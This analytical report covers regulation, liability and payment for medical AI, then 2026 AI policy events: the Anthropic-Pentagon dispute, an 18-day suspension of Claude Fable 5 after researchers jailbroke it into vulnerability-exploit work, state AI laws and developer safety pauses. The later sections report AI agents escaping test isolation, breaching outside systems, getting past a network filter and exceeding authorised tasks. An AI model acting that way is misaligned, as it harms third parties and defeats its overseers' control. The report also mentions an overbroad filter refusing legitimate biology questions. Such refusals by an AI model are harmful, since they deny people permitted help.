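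States are still deciding who should be liable when driverless cars crash. A bill in Ohio would require robotaxi companies to carry $1 million of insurance. A lawyer quoted in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* fears that injured people would have to prove a design flaw, and wants owners or manufacturers to be liable automatically. Automatic liability would raise companies' costs, but they would know in advance what a crash would cost them, which could make insurance easier to price.

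### Clearance, payment and use of medical AI

Before medical software can change care, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear it, someone has to pay for it, and doctors have to use it. Companies usually get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often by testing it on stored images, without a trial on patients. By July 2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries, roughly three quarters of them for radiology.

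US insurers rarely pay separately for medical AI, even when the FDA has authorised it. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023, by which time the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices. They found billing codes for only 16 AI procedures, and only two of these had more than 10,000 claims. These figures understate use because claims don't capture software that hospitals buy from their own budgets.

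| Tool | FDA authorisation | Medicare payment or billing code | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms | 1998 | 2002 | About three quarters of Medicare screening mammograms by 2008 |
| Heart-scan analysis for blocked arteries | 2014 | 2018 | 67,306 claims by mid-2023 |
| Autonomous test for diabetic eye disease | 2018 | 2021 | 15,097 claims by mid-2023 |

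Three or four years passed between each tool's authorisation and the start of payment for it. Faster clearance would have done little to increase use during that time, because few clinics will buy a test that they can't bill for.

Payment alone wasn't enough to get clinics to use the eye test, which detects disease without a doctor reading the image. Clinics also have to buy a camera, train staff and fit the test into a visit. Those that do can get many more patients examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI test at their clinic or to the usual referral, which required a second appointment with an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others.

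Radiologists widely adopted the mammogram software once Medicare paid extra for it, but it didn't help. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that biopsies rose by about 20% at clinics that introduced it, with no clear gain in cancers found. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without it and found no improvement in accuracy. The FDA had approved the software and insurers had paid for it, so the remaining limit was the technology, and easing the payment constraint mostly led to unnecessary tests.

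Newer software is better. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI software was used to choose whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and did 44% fewer readings. American clinics would save less work because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

### Why radiologists still do the reading

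In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI. The effect of AI also depends on how radiologists use its advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Their average accuracy didn't improve, because they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own findings.

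Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) observed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time reading images and the rest on procedures, consultations, teaching and other work. By Amdahl's law, if reading images took no time, they could do at most 1.56 times as much work.

Malpractice law gives doctors another reason for caution. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. Doctors who expect this may follow every alert or avoid the software altogether, and neither saves much work.

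AI scribes, which write notes from a recorded consultation, generally need no FDA clearance, and the doctor remains responsible for the note. At one large medical group in California, more than 7,000 doctors used them in about 2.5 million visits in just over a year, without an insurer paying for each use. The group estimated that the scribes saved nearly 16,000 hours, or about 23 seconds a visit. Doctors also said they could give patients more attention, which may explain the rapid adoption better than the time saved.

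### Looser rules and an AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation as a medical device. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules on such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasoning. Software that analyses scans still needs clearance, so the change does little for radiology, where most cleared devices are.

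A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the risk of using medical AI without clearance. The records company Epic supplied it to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that at one hospital system it missed two thirds of sepsis cases while setting off alerts for 18% of all patients. Clearance doesn't guarantee that a tool works well either, as the mammogram software showed. Hospitals need to test a tool on their own patients whether or not it has been cleared, and many smaller ones lack the staff.

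Utah has gone further and relaxed the requirement for a doctor. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, under a programme that suspends particular state rules for a trial. Controlled drugs such as opioids are excluded. Licensing was clearly the constraint here, since state law reserved the decision for people regardless of what the software could do. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so liability was dealt with at the start.

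The company's main evidence at the launch was that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, which were not prescription renewals. Agreement with a doctor also doesn't show that either was right. In Utah, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI acts alone. If they found no mistakes in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Detecting rare harms, such as a dangerous interaction with a drug the patient forgot to mention, would require many thousands of renewals and a comparison group of patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

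## Case reports of political disputes and safety pauses in 2026

The political disputes and safety pauses of 2026 give the same kind of evidence about AI as a medical case report gives about a drug. A case report can explain how the drug harmed one patient and how long recovery took, but not how that patient would have done without it. Similarly, court rulings and company statements establish who stopped what, why, and usually for how long, but not what a company would otherwise have built or sold. Anthropic, for example, can't be compared with an identical company that the government left alone.

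### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The longest halt began as a contract dispute. The US military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, including for classified work. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, after talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because it had already built Claude into military systems, according to PBS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in defence work. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically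 reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| 27 August | The same judge rules the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation, under another law |
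| Early October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she pointed out Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before he called the company a threat.

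The appeals court considered a different statute and voted 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse military tasks, whatever the company's motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), which is largely true of any company that supplies an AI model.

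A defence contractor has to follow the stricter ruling, just as a chip sale to China needs permission from both governments. But FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reports that civilian agencies could still buy Claude for $1 per user in October. The defence ban may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

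### What the ban did to use and sales

The Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline to stop using Claude. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays BBC reports that staff were still using it in late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the military's main system for sorting intelligence, and replacing it there was slow. Contractors had warned in March that recertifying systems could take months, and some military users delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to pass (Air Force Times, 2026). A Pentagon memo had also allowed exemptions beyond six months, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

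*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of 11 September, officials were ready to move all classified work to other models by October. The Pentagon had meanwhile signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Military use of AI therefore shifted between suppliers, and there is no public evidence that total use fell.

For the Pentagon, the constraint was Anthropic's contract terms, which it removed by changing supplier. It is hard to see what the military gained. The appeals court cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, but Anthropic later resolved those problems. The department spent seven months replacing a tool that many of its staff wanted to keep.

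Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including hundreds of millions from Pentagon work, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. A company lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about staying, Metz reported.

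Yet Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. The prospectus puts government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*.

This growth doesn't prove Rao wrong, because he was describing what would happen if the government's actions stood, and a judge blocked them 27 days after Trump's order. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. And if it was short of computing capacity, as much of the industry was, it would have given a departing customer's chips to one who was waiting, so the loss wouldn't appear in total sales. The case is good evidence that a government can push one supplier out of one market,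 but it's hard to estimate the supplier's losses from it.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected partners for defensive security work. Customers lost access to both models three days later.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With a working nationality check, it could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider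 whether they now need such checks.

Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could repeat the test because the models it named were on the market.

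Fortune (2026) reported that some people saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That suggests a wider worry about models with strong hacking skills, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

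On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, a count that Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to the older Opus 4.8.

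The suspension halted deployment, though older Claude models stayed available. The order didn't affect training, except that Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use the company's best models in their work. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research time Anthropic lost because of that restriction.

A sudden order could also slow releases that it doesn't cover. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model for fear of a similar order. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so any hesitation was short, although the public record wouldn't show whether it had privately dropped an earlier launch date. Forecasters at FutureSearch thought the ban lowered the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October and warned in it that similar restrictions could return.

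The lasting change may be an extra step before launch, because Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. This step adds no delay if the government tests while Anthropic does its own final checks, but if testing starts only after those checks, it delays each of these launches by the full length of the tests.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much new capability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on new capability, since weaker models could do the same thing. An agreed scale might have allowed a repair while the model stayed on sale, instead of an 18-day shutdown, but only if officials had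 accepted the score.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

The Trump administration has mostly complained about AI regulation by the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so overriding these laws still requires Congress or a court.

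States kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2025 that bans AI from providing therapy.

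Only the Illinois law is known to have kept a product from users. The company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked it in the state and urged people there to complain to their legislators. No frontier developer has publicly blamed a state law for delaying a general-purpose model, which is unsurprising because neither California nor New York requires permission before a release. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Publishing safety plans still takes staff time, and a company might quietly drop a risky product to avoid reporting on it later. But the federal government, which had argued for more than a year that the states were holding AI back, was responsible for the clearest forced withdrawal of a frontier model in 2026.

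Overriding state laws would therefore do little to speed up the next frontier model, at least while those laws require only disclosure. It could matter more for products that states ban, such as AI therapists, or for future laws that require approval. Supporters of overriding state laws also argue that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak examples because their main duties fall on a few very large developers.

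The November 2026 elections made further state AI laws more likely, because the new governors who campaigned against data centres may be open to other limits on AI, though they will still need their legislatures' support. A federal law that overrides state laws would need 60 votes in the Senate unless senators change their rules, so its supporters will probably have to offer national safety requirements in return. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a bargain could replace state disclosure laws with stricter federal ones, in which case overriding the states would not reduce the constraints on developers.

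### The developers' own pauses

AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026, after their models broke out of tests. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

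| Developer | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Most tool-using work with its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

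In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results on practice tasks, so an agent with internet access may practise on real systems. OpenAI described the August pauses in its September post *Path to Astra*. It announced the next pause after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

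The August pauses are over. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, so OpenAI's progress didn't end in September. The ranking doesn't show when OpenAI's pause ended, because the company may have done much of the training before it began.

If a leading developer's models gain 14 to 15 points a year on the Epoch index, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave them about half a point lower, which is too little to detect, even if the developer never made up the time. OpenAI's pause in August also covered only part of its training, and the staff and chips could do other work. GPT-6 Astra began its release six days after the largest run restarted, so the launch can't have been waiting for that run. Any delay probably fell on a later model.

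Anthropic's pause is just as hard to detect in the data. METR measured an acceleration at the company over the past year, which makes a lasting slowdown unlikely. But losing a few weeks would hardly change that result, so it can't rule out a short delay.

### The case for "an extra year or two"

Some people now want a far longer, deliberate delay. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for "an extra year or two". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and eventually cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to bring in outside evaluators too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

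At the recent rate of progress, the Epoch index rises more in a year than it did between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart. To delay progress by a year without stopping completely, developers would have to work at half their present pace for two years. A delay that long would be easy to measure, unlike any of the pauses so far.

The case for slowing down depends on how people would use the time. If harm from AI can come sooner than most of the benefits, as Jones argues, extra time could let hospitals, banks and software companies repair their systems before stronger models arrive. The case against is that slowing down would also delay useful results and would not fix anything by itself. If companies spent an extra year building more data centres and governments wrote no rules, the world would then face the same risks with more compute ready to use.

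According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same, and says the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. In February the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic could still believe that everyone should slow down, because a company that stops alone loses customers while its rivals keep advancing. Its position also means that Amodei's proposal requires little of Anthropic until its competitors agree to it.

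The White House has refused to mandate safety pauses. In late September Trump said that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The administration had switched off the best publicly available Claude model three months earlier, so it seems to object to slowing the whole industry rather than to stopping a particular product.

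Competition with China is the usual reason for that refusal. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six and a half months behind. If so, and if they kept their present pace, they would catch up well before the end of a one-year American stop. But to the extent that they depend on copying American models, their progress would slow as they approached the frontier. The US would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down than this calculation suggests, though nobody knows how much less.

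### Whether missing safeguards cause longer stops

People who want fast progress also have a reason to support safeguards if an accident would delay work for longer than preventing it would. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 seems to be an example. After its containment failed, it paused training twice within about two months and abandoned a release.

However, the length of those pauses is a misleading measure of the accident's effects. OpenAI spent at least part of the time building safeguards that it had needed even before the accident. If that work takes two weeks either way, the accident only changed when OpenAI did it, and the extra delay comes from doing it while training is stopped. Engineers who build containment alongside a new model may not delay it at all, just as a permit doesn't delay a data centre if the chips take longer to arrive. Counting lost training days also leaves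 out the investigations and the harm to another company that the accident caused.

A safeguard can save time, as it did in Anthropic's launch of Fable 5. The company wasn't sure it could separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, so it launched with a filter that blocked a very broad range of them and narrowed it later. In the meantime, the model refused many legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the reasoning is sound, because a crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one.

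Good safeguards did not prevent the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, and by the company's account, government testers later agreed that the result was very strong. The model still went offline for 18 days over a weakness that had caused no known harm. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was.

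Cruise is the strongest example for the argument that caution is faster, since one accident and the company's handling of it helped to end its robotaxi business. The strongest counterexample is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic had no accident but lost the military's business because it insisted on keeping two limits. That loss of business has lasted longer than every 2026 training pause with a known length. A company deciding whether to keep such limits can't assume that caution will always be faster, particularly when its customer wants them removed.
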